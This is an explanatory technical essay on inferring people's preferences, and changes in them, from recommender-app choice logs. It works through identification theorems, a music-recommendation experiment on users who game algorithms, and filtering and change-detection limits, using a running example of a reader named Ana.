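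If Ana always opens politics instead of sport, she may like politics better and choose what she likes, have no preference and follow a fixed rule of opening politics, or like sport better and choose what she likes least. The logit rule allows the last explanation if $\mu$ can be negative, since reversing the signs of both $\mu$ and the utility difference leaves every choice probability the same. Observing her choices from more menus wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since each can match her behaviour on all of them.

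Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its goals. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each absurd account needs only that information and a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs of a sensible account also adds very little length.

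They argue that the account most of us would accept is longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture. The formal results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

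In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. If she wants to win money, she must think his hand is probably weaker. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she must think it is probably stronger. We could watch her play when she knows his cards, but to interpret what she did, we would still have to assume she pursues her goals sensibly.

The problem extends to preference change. Suppose manipulative advertising leads someone to buy a product. Her goals may have changed, and she is pursuing the new ones rationally, or they may be the same and the advertising has overridden them. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after. A recommender that maximised her satisfaction would count the purchase as a success under the first account and a harm under the second.

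Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient for the task. They argue that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions of this kind that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

Even a weak assumption can help to detect a change in preference. If Ana's planner, including her beliefs, is the same in January and June but she behaves differently in the same circumstances, her goals must have changed, because one planner can't turn the same goals into two patterns of behaviour. This doesn't show how her goals changed. Assuming that she tends to choose what she likes rules out the reversed account, in which she tends to choose what she dislikes. An analyst who makes the stronger assumption that every mistake is random noise risks interpreting a mistake Ana makes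 repeatedly as something she wants.

### Users who choose for the algorithm

Recommender systems give people a reason to look ahead, because what they click today affects what they are offered later. Suppose a sport article is worth 1 more to Ana than closing the app, but she expects that opening it will fill her menus with sport for the next three days and make her 0.5 worse off each day. With $\beta = 0.9$, the discounted future loss is $0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) \approx 1.22$, so opening the article has a net value of −0.22. Under the logit rule she opens it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if the app didn't learn from her clicks.

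Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half the participants that the study would end with personalised recommendations, and the other half that it was about the tastes of the general population. After a five-minute warm-up session, they told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes in the second session, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third neither. The player chose all the songs in both sessions at random, so neither the participants' tastes nor their songs differed systematically between groups.

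| Comparison | Average difference in likes and dislikes per person |
|---|---|
| Told that likes matter more, compared with no information | +2.9 |
| Told that listening time matters more, compared with no information | −3.0 |
| Expecting personalised recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 |

People who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. An analyst who didn't know about the instructions might conclude that the first group had much stronger feelings about music. People who expected recommendations skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song.

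Participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions never mentioned likes. The promise of recommendations may also have made people pay more attention, which would make them more active even if they weren't trying to influence the algorithm. Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between the promise and knowing how the algorithm worked, though one might expect the promise to strengthen the effect of that knowledge if people were trying to influence the algorithm.

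In a survey after the experiment, about 47 per cent of participants described changing their behaviour to influence recommendations on real platforms, and 28 per cent said they didn't. ChatGPT classified these answers in ten sessions, and its totals varied widely between sessions, so the percentages are rough. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing more punk. The experiment covered only music, and participants were told how the algorithm worked, which real platforms rarely explain.

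Carroll and colleagues hoped to learn how menus change preferences by combining logs from different recommenders. Strategic behaviour makes this harder. If users adapt to each algorithm, a new recommender changes the choice model as well as the menus. An analyst who assumes the choice model is stable will then mistake the adaptation for a change in taste.

An app could reduce the problem by making some sessions private at random and telling users that it won't learn from them. Users who believe this have no reason to choose things in those sessions just to influence the algorithm. Sessions that users make private themselves would be less informative about their general tastes, because several of Cen and colleagues' participants used private browsing specifically for things they found embarrassing or didn't want to see again.

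## Which assumptions make the law of preference change recoverable?

A simple hidden Markov model lets Ana's taste change but assumes yesterday's click has no effect on today's. Kasahara and Shimotsu allow that effect but assume each person's type never changes. Hu and Shum (2012) allow both in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*. They prove that an analyst can recover a hidden state that changes over time and interacts with choices, without assuming a formula such as the logit.

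Let $w_t = (x_t, s_t)$ stand for everything in Ana's log for day $t$, meaning her click and her menu. The theorem concerns the joint law

$$P(w_t, u_t \mid w_{t-1}, u_{t-1}),$$

which contains the choice model, the transition law and the app's rule for making menus. Adding up over $w_t$ gives $P(u_t \mid w_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$, which describes how yesterday's menu and click affect today's taste. Under five assumptions, the records of many people over five consecutive days determine the joint law. If the law is the same every day, four days are enough.

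### What the theorem assumes about Ana

The Markov property requires that today's log entry and taste depend on the past only through yesterday's entry and taste. This is false if Ana tires of sport only after a week of it, or if the app builds its menus from a month of clicks. The analyst can sometimes repair the model by adding a running count of sport articles to $w_t$, but must then estimate many more combinations.

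The next assumption is limited feedback:

$$P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, u_t, u_{t-1}) = P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, u_t).$$

One assumption is that yesterday's taste affects today's menu and click only through yesterday's log entry or today's taste. Ana might open a sport article today because she bookmarked it yesterday, even though she has since lost interest in sport. If the log leaves out bookmarks, the assumption is false. It is also false if the app uses reading times to build menus and the analyst has only the clicks.

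Recovery also requires enough variation in behavior. People with the same log entry today but different preference states must behave differently tomorrow, and no state's probabilities for tomorrow's entry can be a weighted combination of the other states' probabilities. This fails if there are more states than distinct log entries, so with two articles on an unchanging menu, at most two states can be recovered. Older clicks must also carry information about today's state that yesterday's entry doesn't, which fails if Ana draws a new taste every night.

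The fourth assumption, distinct eigenvalues, requires the connection between yesterday's log entry and today's to be different in each preference state. The proof below shows why this is necessary.

Finally, the analyst must be able to order the states by some known feature of people's later behaviour, such as its average or median. With two states, politics and sports, the analyst might assume that people in the politics state are more likely to open politics the next day. But after an election, people in the politics state may be tired of the subject and open it less often than sports fans who are catching up. An analyst who relied on the usual order would swap the two states on that day and conclude that nearly everyone's taste had changed overnight.

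### The eigenvalue argument

An example with a fixed menu of one politics article and one sport article shows how the proof works. Ana keeps her state overnight with probability 0.8, and she opens the politics article with the following probabilities.

| | Opened politics yesterday | Opened sport yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Politics state | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sport state | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The analyst knows none of these numbers but has the picks of many such readers from Monday to Thursday. Code politics as 1 and sport as 0. For each Wednesday pick $x_3$ and Tuesday pick $x_2$, the analyst makes a two-by-two table $L(x_3, x_2)$, with a column for each Monday pick and a row for each Thursday pick. Each entry is the probability of the Wednesday and Thursday picks, given the Monday and Tuesday picks. The Markov and limited-feedback assumptions imply that

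$$L(x_3, x_2) = F(x_3)\,D(x_3, x_2)\,G(x_2).$$

Each column of $F(x_3)$ gives Thursday's choice probabilities for people who picked $x_3$ on Wednesday and were in a particular state that day. The diagonal matrix $D(x_3,x_2)$ contains the probability, for each state, of picking $x_3$ on Wednesday after picking $x_2$ on Tuesday. $G(x_2)$ gives the probability of each state on Wednesday, given the picks on Monday and Tuesday.

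Since $F$ doesn't involve Tuesday's pick and $G$ doesn't involve Wednesday's, Hu and Shum can eliminate the unknown matrices in three steps:

1. Compute $A = L(1,1)\,L(0,1)^{-1}$. Both tables contain $G(1)$, which cancels.
2. Compute $B = L(1,0)\,L(0,0)^{-1}$. Here $G(0)$ cancels.
3. Compute $AB^{-1}$. Now $F(0)$ cancels too, leaving $AB^{-1} = F(1)\,K\,F(1)^{-1}$, where $K$ is diagonal.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors of $AB^{-1}$ are the columns of $F(1)$, and its eigenvalues are the entries of $K$, which are

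$$k_u = \frac{P(1 \mid 1, u)\,P(0 \mid 0, u)}{P(0 \mid 1, u)\,P(1 \mid 0, u)}.$$

This is the factor by which having opened politics yesterday multiplies the odds of opening it today, for someone now in state $u$. In the politics state the odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so $k = 6$. In the sport state they rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so $k = 2.25$. In this example,

$$AB^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 6.73 & -2.31 \\ 1.41 & 1.52 \end{pmatrix},$$

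which multiplies the list (0.76, 0.24) by 6 and the list (0.34, 0.66) by 2.25. Each list must add up to 1 because it contains probabilities. So people who opened politics on Wednesday open it again on Thursday with probability 0.76 if they were in one state and 0.34 if they were in the other. The ordering assumption names the first of these the politics state.

The joint law for Wednesday follows by matrix multiplication:

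$$F_3(x_3)^{-1}\,L(x_3,x_2)\,N(x_2)^{-1}\,F_2(x_2).$$

Here $N(x_2)$ is the observed table of Wednesday's picks by Monday's picks among people who picked $x_2$ on Tuesday. $F_3$ is the matrix just found for Wednesday, and $F_2$ is the corresponding matrix for Tuesday. If the law is the same every day, $F_2$ equals $F_3$, and four days are enough. Otherwise the analyst has to find $F_2$ by repeating the argument one day earlier, which also requires Sunday's picks.

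In 200 simulated samples of 50,000 people, Hu and Shum compared this procedure with one that also used data on the hidden states. The average estimates differed by less than 0.02, but the procedure that used only observed behaviour was much less precise. Its estimate of one probability, about 0.15, had a standard error of 0.135, compared with 0.0075 when the hidden states were included.

### When the states respond to habit in the same way

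If people in the sport state instead opened politics with probability 0.4 after opening it the day before, the odds would rise sixfold in both states. $AB^{-1}$ would then be 6 times the identity matrix, and every nonzero vector would be an eigenvector, so we couldn't use the eigenvectors to identify the two states. This happens whenever yesterday's click adds the same amount to an option's utility in every state, which is the usual way to include habit in a logit model.

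If there is no habit, both eigenvalues are 1. The three-view argument for hidden Markov models still works in that case if Ana's taste moves independently of her clicks, but the analyst needs another argument if her clicks change her taste. Varied menus don't make the eigenvalues differ if the app chooses them using only the previous day's log entry, because the menu rule then multiplies every state's eigenvalue by the same factor.

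Hu and Shum illustrate the problem with John Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager who decided each week whether to replace an engine. They add a hidden state that changes over time, such as road conditions. If this state affects only how attractive it is to keep the old engine, their assumptions fail when they use mileage to infer it, because mileage after a replacement has the same distribution whatever the hidden state. If the state also affects how fast mileage accumulates, the method can work. For Ana, reading time could serve the same purpose as mileage, as long as it depends on her taste.

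If her preference is a single continuous number, Hu and Shum's main result applies only when the log includes something continuous, such as reading time. They warn that with only discrete observations, such as clicks on a short list of articles, the model may not be identified without further assumptions.

A model that fails their conditions may still be identified. *Hidden Rust Models* (Connault, 2014) shows how to check models with finitely many states and options. The probability of any sequence of clicks is a polynomial, or a ratio of polynomials, in the choice and transition probabilities. Finding observationally equivalent models therefore means solving a system of polynomial equations. Connault proves that the solutions have the same structure for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero, so an analyst can draw one set of parameters at random and check whether any others,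 apart from relabellings, give the same probabilities. If none do, the model is generically identified.

The draw has to come from the model the analyst intends to use, because a model in which habit adds the same amount in every state might lie entirely inside the exceptional set of a more general model. Connault also proves that if an unlimited record identifies a discrete model, a long enough finite record does too, though it can require many more than four days.

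### Knowing the choice model

An analyst who knows how closely choices follow tastes needs fewer days of data. In the symmetric model without habit, two mornings of choices, instead of three, are then enough to show how often readers change state. But suppose readers repeat their pick 66 per cent of the time, and the analyst assumes they follow their taste with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.8. The analyst would then conclude that readers change state more than four times as often as they do, and would need a third morning to detect the mistake.

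The form of the choice model can also separate habit from fixed tastes. Suppose each reader's log-odds of opening politics are a personal constant $\alpha$, plus $\gamma$ if she opened politics the day before. Compare the sequence sport, sport, politics, politics with the sequence sport, politics, sport, politics. Among readers who begin with sport, the first is $e^{\gamma}$ times as common as the second, whatever their values of $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ cancels from the ratio. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) develops this approach for people who plan ahead. Its results require that fixed tastes and the effects of past choices enter utility as separate terms.

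The cancellation works only if $\alpha$ stays fixed. If readers have no habit and always follow their taste, which stays the same overnight with probability 0.66, they produce the first sequence 3.8 times as often as the second. An analyst who assumes $\alpha$ is fixed would attribute this difference to a habit of $\gamma = 1.33$.

Relaxing the assumption about how the disturbances are distributed can leave a set of possible parameter values instead of a single answer. Rust assumed a logistic distribution in his bus model. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses a more flexible distribution and recovers such a set.

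### Options whose value stays the same

If closing the app is worth the same to Ana in January and June, the analyst can tell whether she has come to like politics more or everything else less. But a rival app might make closing this one more attractive. Her choices would then look the same as if she had lost interest in the news and valued every article less.

We can also tell a stronger preference from less noise by observing choices between two options whose values stay constant. Suppose the app offers a crossword and a weather forecast whose values to Ana don't change. She chooses politics over sport with probability 0.73 in January and 0.88 in June. If she chooses the crossword over the forecast with probability 0.73 in both months, the noise hasn't changed, so her preference for politics over sport has doubled. If that probability also rises to 0.88, the noise has halved and her preference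 for politics over sport is the same.

Money can serve as a measure of value too. Connault studies the attendance of teachers in rural India whose monthly pay depended on how many days they worked, and models their willingness to work as a hidden state that changes over time. The model can express the value of a day off in rupees at each level of willingness, which is meaningful as long as a rupee is worth the same to a teacher at every level.

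### Menus assigned at random

Random assignment separates the effect of menus from changes that would have happened anyway. The app could give a random half of its readers a month of sport-heavy menus and the other half a month of politics-heavy menus, then show everyone the same menu. If 55 per cent of the first group then open sport, compared with 45 per cent of the second, the menus caused the 10-point gap, because the groups were alike at the start apart from chance differences.

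This is an effect on choices, which may or may not come from preferences. If $s$ is the earlier menu and $s'$ the common menu at the end, the experiment identifies

$$P(x \mid s', s) = \sum_u P(x \mid s', u, s)\,P(u \mid s).$$

The earlier menu appears in both terms on the right. It may have changed how a reader with a given preference chooses (the first term) or readers' preferences themselves (the second). We can't use randomisation to distinguish a changed preference from a new habit, or from the discovery that the sport writers are good, because the menus could have caused any of the three.

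To attribute the gap to preferences, the analyst has to assume that the earlier menu affects later choices only through $u$. The estimated change in preferences then depends on how closely choices follow them. If readers follow their taste with probability 0.9, the share of readers in the sport state must differ by 12.5 percentage points between the groups. If they follow it with probability 0.75, the difference must be 20 points. The analyst can determine which probability is right from several days of picks from each group, provided that a hidden Markov model describes those picks.

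The experiment also covers only the menus it used. Predicting the effect of a year of sport, or of alternating weeks, requires a transition law that still holds under the new sequence.

### Variables that affect only one part of the model

An exclusion restriction can help where an experiment on the menus isn't possible. Berry and Compiani (2023), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, use variables that changed past decisions but have no direct effect on today's and are independent of the hidden state. They study firms deciding whether to operate in a market. Past regulation, for example, may have influenced which firms entered, and firms already in the market don't pay the entry cost again.

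Their simplest model also applies to readers. Each reader has a reluctance to open sport, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population and may persist from day to day. She opens sport if her reluctance is below a cutoff, which is $\tau_1$ if she opened sport yesterday and $\tau_0 \le \tau_1$ if she didn't. Suppose the app put sport at the top of the screen yesterday for a random half of readers. Today 60 per cent of that half open sport, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

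Reluctance has the same distribution in both halves, so each share lies between $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$. Therefore $\tau_0$ is at most 0.4 and $\tau_1$ is at least 0.6, so opening sport yesterday raises the cutoff by at least 0.2. This calculation makes no assumption about how reluctance changes over time. Without the random layout, the analyst might see only that half of all readers open sport and that many of them also opened it yesterday. Persistent reluctance could explain both facts without any habit.

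Data from another day can rule out completely fixed reluctance. If reluctance never changed, nobody could skip sport on Monday, open it on Tuesday and skip it on Wednesday, because opening sport can only raise the cutoff. In simulations by Berry and Compiani, a weak instrument left a wide range of possible parameter values. A stronger one narrowed the range enough to exclude the estimates from a standard method that ignores persistence.

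The hidden variable in their model evolves independently of people's actions. If reading about sport yesterday made Ana fonder of it, yesterday's layout also changed her reluctance, and the two are not independent. The 20-point difference between the halves would then include a change in preference as well as any habit.

The reverse restriction uses a variable that changes preferences but not the way people with a given preference choose. In Hu and Shum's proof, this variable is Monday's pick, which helps to predict Wednesday's state but has no further effect on Thursday's pick. An early draft by Hu and Shum describes it as an instrument for the hidden state. An outside event could also work. If a city's team wins at the weekend, more residents may be in the sport state on Monday, which helps the analyst work out how people in each state choose. One pick per person isn't enough, since many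 combinations of states and choice probabilities could produce the same shares. The restriction fails if the win leads to better sport articles, because people would then open more of them without any change in their preferences.

### A transition law shared across people

Pooling many people's short records helps estimate rare changes only if everyone's taste changes by the same law. Suppose instead that readers always follow their taste, but half of them never change it and the other half redraw it at random every night. The group as a whole repeats the previous day's pick 75 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes one law with two states would conclude that everyone keeps their taste with probability 0.75.

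Data from a third day would refute the single law. It predicts that 62.5 per cent of readers will make the same pick two days apart, but 75 per cent do. The analyst could respond by allowing two types of reader or by adding more hidden states. A four-state model in which readers never cross from one pair of states to the other is equivalent to a model with two permanent types.

*Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) lets people differ permanently along a continuous range. It assumes that there are more continuous observed variables than options, and that yesterday's choice isn't one of the variables that influence today's. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) extends Kasahara and Shimotsu's proof to people who make two decisions at once, such as which article to open and how long to read it. It allows past choices to influence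 current ones, but assumes each person's type is permanent.

### Which assumptions can choices test?

| Assumption | What it helps to recover | How it fails | Can choice data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov property and limited feedback | The joint law of choices and preferences, with the next three assumptions | Long memory, or bookmarks missing from the log | Only together with the rest of the model |
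| Enough variation | How people in each state behave | Tastes redrawn every night, or more states than distinct log entries | Yes, for a given number of states |
| Distinct eigenvalues | Which behaviour belongs to which state | Habit adds the same amount to utility in every state | Yes |
| Ordering of states | The names of the states, matched across days | An event reverses the usual order | Generally not |
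| Known choice model | The rate of change, from fewer days | People make more slips than assumed | Often, with a longer record |
| One option of constant value | Whether one option gained value or the others lost it | A rival app makes closing this one more attractive | No |
| Two options of constant value | Whether tastes grew stronger or noise fell | The difference in their values changes | Only with a third such option |
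| Random menus | The effect of menus on later choices | The app departs from the random assignment | Partly, by comparing the groups' earlier choices |
| A variable that affected only past choices | Bounds on the effect of past choices | It also changed tastes | Partly, since the bounds may contradict each other |
| A variable that affects only preferences | How people in each state choose, given several picks per person | It also changes the articles | Partly, with enough picks |
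| Shared transition law | Rates of rare changes, from short records | People's tastes change by different laws | Often, with three or more days |

Some of these assumptions are partly conventions. Naming the states on one day, or setting the scale $\mu$ to 1 within a month, doesn't change any prediction about choices, but keeping the same names or scale over time is a claim about Ana. If that claim is false, a stable taste can appear to change, even though it may be impossible to refute the claim from choices alone.

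The theorem also has testable consequences. Its eigenvalues must be positive, and its eigenvectors can't contain negative probabilities. Hu and Shum point out that different sets of observations can give the same eigenvectors. With three or more articles, the analyst can repeat the calculation with different pairs of articles and check whether the results agree. If they don't, at least one assumption is false, but the disagreement may not show which. Either adding a third preference state or letting habit depend on more past choices might make the model fit, but the two changes imply different histories of Ana's taste.

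## How closely can one person's preference be followed?

Suppose the analyst knows that Ana has no habit, notices both articles and isn't learning anything, and that her clicks come from the two-state hidden Markov model. The analyst also knows that Ana opens the article her state favours with probability $a = 0.9$ and keeps her state overnight with probability $q = 0.75$. The only unknown is her state each morning.

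### Following Ana from one click to the next

Filtering estimates today's state from the clicks up to and including today's. Bechhoefer (2015), in *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics*, sets out the calculation for a two-state model like Ana's, although his subject is physics. Let $p_t$ be the probability that Ana is in the politics state, given her clicks up to day $t$. The filter repeats two steps:

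1. Predict. Ana may change state overnight, so before her next click the probability is $\pi_{t+1} = q\,p_t + (1-q)(1-p_t)$.
2. Update. If she then opens politics, Bayes' rule gives
$$p_{t+1} = \frac{a\,\pi_{t+1}}{a\,\pi_{t+1} + (1-a)(1-\pi_{t+1})}.$$
If she opens sport, $a$ and $1-a$ change places.

One politics click raises the probability that the person prefers politics from 0.50 to 0.90. Overnight it falls to 0.70. A second politics click would then raise it to 0.95, or a sport click would lower it to 0.21.

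Further politics clicks add very little. The probability never rises above 0.96, however long the run, because the overnight fall cancels the increase from the last click. Even after an endless run, it falls to 0.73 overnight, and a single sport click then lowers it to 0.23. The filter's best guess is therefore always the state that matches the latest click. That guess is wrong on 10 per cent of mornings, however many clicks the analyst has.

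*Scanning and Sequential Decision Making for Multi-Dimensional Data* (Cohen, Weissman and Merhav, 2007) calls this rule "say-what-you-see" and notes that in some cases no filter can do better. Ana's earlier clicks still affect how much the analyst should trust the guess. If she clicks on sport on the first morning, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is in the sport state, but after a long run of politics clicks the chance is only 77 per cent.

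In Bechhoefer's example, the state changes with probability 0.2 at each step and 30 per cent of observations are wrong. The filter's confidence reaches at most about 0.85. The filter is still wrong almost 30 per cent of the time, because it rarely overrules an observation and its confidence is barely above one half when it does. Bechhoefer calls 7 per cent a noticeable improvement on 30 per cent, but 7 per cent is how often the filter disagrees with the latest observation, not how often it is wrong.

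### Using later choices

An analyst who can wait can also use later clicks to estimate an earlier preference, a method called smoothing. Ana opens politics on Monday, and the filter gives a probability of 0.90 that she was in the politics state. Monday's probability rises to 0.95 if she opens politics again on Tuesday and falls to 0.79 if she opens sport instead.

Smoothing helps most when a click differs from those around it. Suppose she opens politics on Monday, sport on Tuesday and politics on Wednesday. On Tuesday the filter gives a probability of 0.79 that she is in the sport state, and Wednesday's click lowers that to 0.62. But even with an endless run of politics clicks on both sides, the probability would still be 0.55. So with these values of $a$ and $q$, the more probable state on any morning is always the one that matches that morning's click, even given the whole record, and the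 analyst still guesses wrong on one morning in ten.

The analyst might instead look for the single most probable trajectory. For an isolated sport click, a slip has probability $0.75 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 \approx 0.056$, counting the two nights on which her state stayed the same. A real change of taste that lasted one day has exactly the same probability, $0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.056$. A record with ten such well-separated clicks therefore has 1,024 trajectories tied for most probable. Allahverdyan (2009), in *On Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Hidden Markov Processes*, finds that such ties are typical over a range of noise levels. With little noise, the most probable trajectory is unique. With intermediate noise, the number of tied trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the record. With even more noise, fewer trajectories tie, but they are poor estimates of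 the true one.

More data do help an analyst who has to estimate $a$ and $q$. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (2015) studies what happens when estimates replace the true parameters in these calculations. The analyst can hope to approach the probability that the true model would give, such as 0.62 for that Tuesday, but not the state itself.

### When the preference drifts continuously

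A similar limit applies if Ana's taste is a number that drifts a little every night. Suppose each night's drift is random with a variance of 0.01, and each morning she gives one article a rating equal to her taste plus noise with a variance of 1. If the drift and noise are normally distributed, the filtering steps become the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity.

Let $P$ be the variance of the analyst's error after today's rating. Overnight it grows to $P + 0.01$. Tomorrow's rating then reduces it, by the usual formula for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement, to $(P+0.01)/(P+0.01+1)$. The error stops shrinking when the two changes cancel:

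$$P = \frac{P + 0.01}{P + 1.01}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P^2 + 0.01P - 0.01 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P \approx 0.095.$$

| Number of ratings | Error variance if her taste is fixed | Error variance if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

The table assumes the analyst knows nothing about her taste before the first rating. Because her taste changes, the analyst can learn no more about her current taste from a lifetime of ratings than from ten or eleven ratings of a taste that stayed fixed. In the filter, a rating's weight falls by about 10 per cent a day, so a week-old rating counts half as much as today's. Later ratings can reduce the error variance for a past morning's taste to 0.050 at best.

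When the drift is slow, the limit is close to the square root of the drift variance times the noise variance. Halving it would require ratings with roughly a quarter of the noise variance. A logit choice between two articles that Ana likes about equally carries roughly as much information about the difference in their utilities as a rating with a noise variance of 4, so learning from such choices instead of ratings would raise the limit to about 0.20. If she strongly prefers one article, her choice carries even less information, because the analyst could have predicted it.

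### How long a switch takes to show

Return to the two states, and suppose Ana has just switched from sport to politics. Each politics click multiplies the odds in favour of a switch by $a/(1-a)$, and each sport click divides them by the same factor. On average, each click after the switch adds

$$D = (2a-1)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

to the logarithm of the odds. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her choice probabilities in the two states, a measure of how quickly data tell two distributions apart. To move from even odds to 100 to 1, the analyst needs about $\log(100)/D$ clicks.

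| | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for each click | 9 | 1.5 |
| Average gain in log-odds, $D$ | 1.76 | 0.081 |
| Clicks to reach 100 to 1 | about 3 | about 57 |

With $a = 0.6$, 57 clicks contain about 34 on politics and 23 on sport, and only the surplus of 11 politics clicks counts as evidence. If Ana's tastes usually last 20 mornings, they will probably have changed again long before the analyst is sure of the first change.

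An analyst could settle for weaker evidence and accept some false alarms. Under a standard rule called CUSUM, a running score rises by one with each politics click, falls by one with each sport click and never goes below zero. The analyst declares a switch to politics when the score reaches a threshold. With $a = 0.9$ and a threshold of 2, the rule raises a false alarm about once in 110 mornings and detects a real switch after 2.3 mornings on average. With $a = 0.6$, the analyst needs a threshold of 6 to keep false alarms about as rare (one in 126 mornings), and the average delay grows to 21 mornings. If tastes last 20 mornings on average, two thirds of them will have ended by then.

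Every rule faces this trade-off. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) recounts Gary Lorden's proof that if false alarms come once in $\gamma$ observations on average, the best possible worst-case delay approaches $\log(\gamma)/D$ as $\gamma$ grows. The result is about very rare false alarms, and at about one in 100 observations the formula greatly overstates the delay for $a = 0.6$, as the CUSUM figure of 21 mornings shows.

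Ana can switch many times, so the share of mornings on which the analyst is wrong may matter more than the delay after any one switch. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, study a simple method that takes the majority of the last $m$ clicks. A longer window averages out more slips but is more likely to contain a switch. They prove that a switch inside the window leads to a wrong guess exactly half the time, averaged over its possible positions and both directions. If $s$ is the probability of a switch each night, the total error is therefore at most

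$$(\text{error of a window with no switch}) + s\,\frac{m-1}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $a = 0.9$, a window of three clicks is wrong at most $0.028 + 0.05 = 7.8$ per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the latest click alone. The full filter is wrong about 7 per cent of the time. With $a = 0.6$, the bound is 40 per cent for one click and slightly higher for three, because the risk of including a switch cancels the gain from averaging. The full filter is wrong on about a third of mornings, and adding all her later clicks lowers this only to around 30 per cent.

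### When the assumed law supplies the answer

So far the analyst has known the transition law exactly. In practice it is partly an assumption, and the less informative the clicks are, the more the estimate depends on it. With $a = 0.9$ again, suppose Ana opens sport once after a long run of politics. An analyst who thinks she keeps the same preference overnight with probability 0.75 will conclude that she has probably switched to sport (77 per cent), whereas one who thinks the probability is 0.95 will conclude that she probably still prefers politics (65 per cent). After a second sport click, both would conclude that she has probably switched.

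Analysts take much longer to agree when choices are noisier. Suppose two analysts both expect long phases, but one thinks Ana spends 80 per cent of her time in the politics state and the other thinks she spends 80 per cent in the sport state. Each believes that her more common state ends with probability 0.02 a night and her less common state with probability 0.08. The first three clicks they see are all on sport.

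| Probability that Ana now prefers politics | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who expects mostly politics | 2% | 57% |
| Analyst who expects mostly sport | 0.3% | 8% |

Chigansky's *On filtering of Markov chains in strong noise* proves a general result of this kind for observations with additive noise. As the noise grows, the filter's probabilities converge to those that the transition law implies without the data.

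The assumed speed of drift matters in the same way for a continuous taste. Suppose Ana's ratings suddenly average one point higher than before. After ten such ratings, an analyst who assumes a drift variance of 0.01 will report that her taste has risen by 0.63, while one who assumes 0.0001 will report a rise of only 0.10 from the same ratings. A published curve of someone's changing taste is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the drift variance the analyst assumed.

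The exact law matters less when switches are rare and choices are clear. In an experiment by Pambukyan and Nersisyan under such conditions, using half or double the true switching rate to choose the window length raised the error by at most 10 and 24 per cent of its value, respectively.

### What other people's choices can add

Data from a million other readers can help the analyst estimate the transition law, and so settle the disagreements above, if Ana's taste changes by the same law as theirs. *Nested hidden Markov chains for modeling dynamic unobserved heterogeneity* (2012) describes the usual set-up for such a panel, in which each person has a separate hidden path and all the paths follow one Markov chain. Once the analyst knows that chain and the choice model, the other readers' data no longer help in estimating Ana's preference. Their clicks depend on their own states, which are independent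 of Ana's, so the probability that she prefers politics after her first two clicks is the same with or without their data.

Other readers' choices would help the analyst track Ana's taste if readers' tastes moved together, as they might during an election, or along common curves like those in Dew and Fan's model of grocery shoppers. Suppose half of Ana's drift variance comes from movements that all readers share, and the analyst can measure these perfectly from everyone else. The analyst then has to learn only the other half from Ana's own choices, and the limit on the error variance falls from 0.095 to 0.068. If 90 per cent of the drift variance is shared, the limit falls to 0.031.

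More choices from Ana herself, made before her taste has time to change, would help more. If she made five independent picks each morning with $a = 0.9$, the majority would be wrong on less than 1 per cent of mornings, compared with 10 per cent for one pick. With $a = 0.6$, the majority would still be wrong on 32 per cent of mornings.

Recent work on dynamic rankings may seem to promise more than this, because it includes proofs that estimates of changing scores converge to the truth. Most of it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which item $i$ has a positive score $\theta_i(t)$ at time $t$ and beats item $j$ with probability

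$$\frac{\theta_i(t)}{\theta_i(t)+\theta_j(t)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the logit rule for two options, with the logarithms of the scores as utilities. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the dynamic version to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who used a state-space model in a 1994 study of sports results, and notes its role in the Glicko system for rating players.

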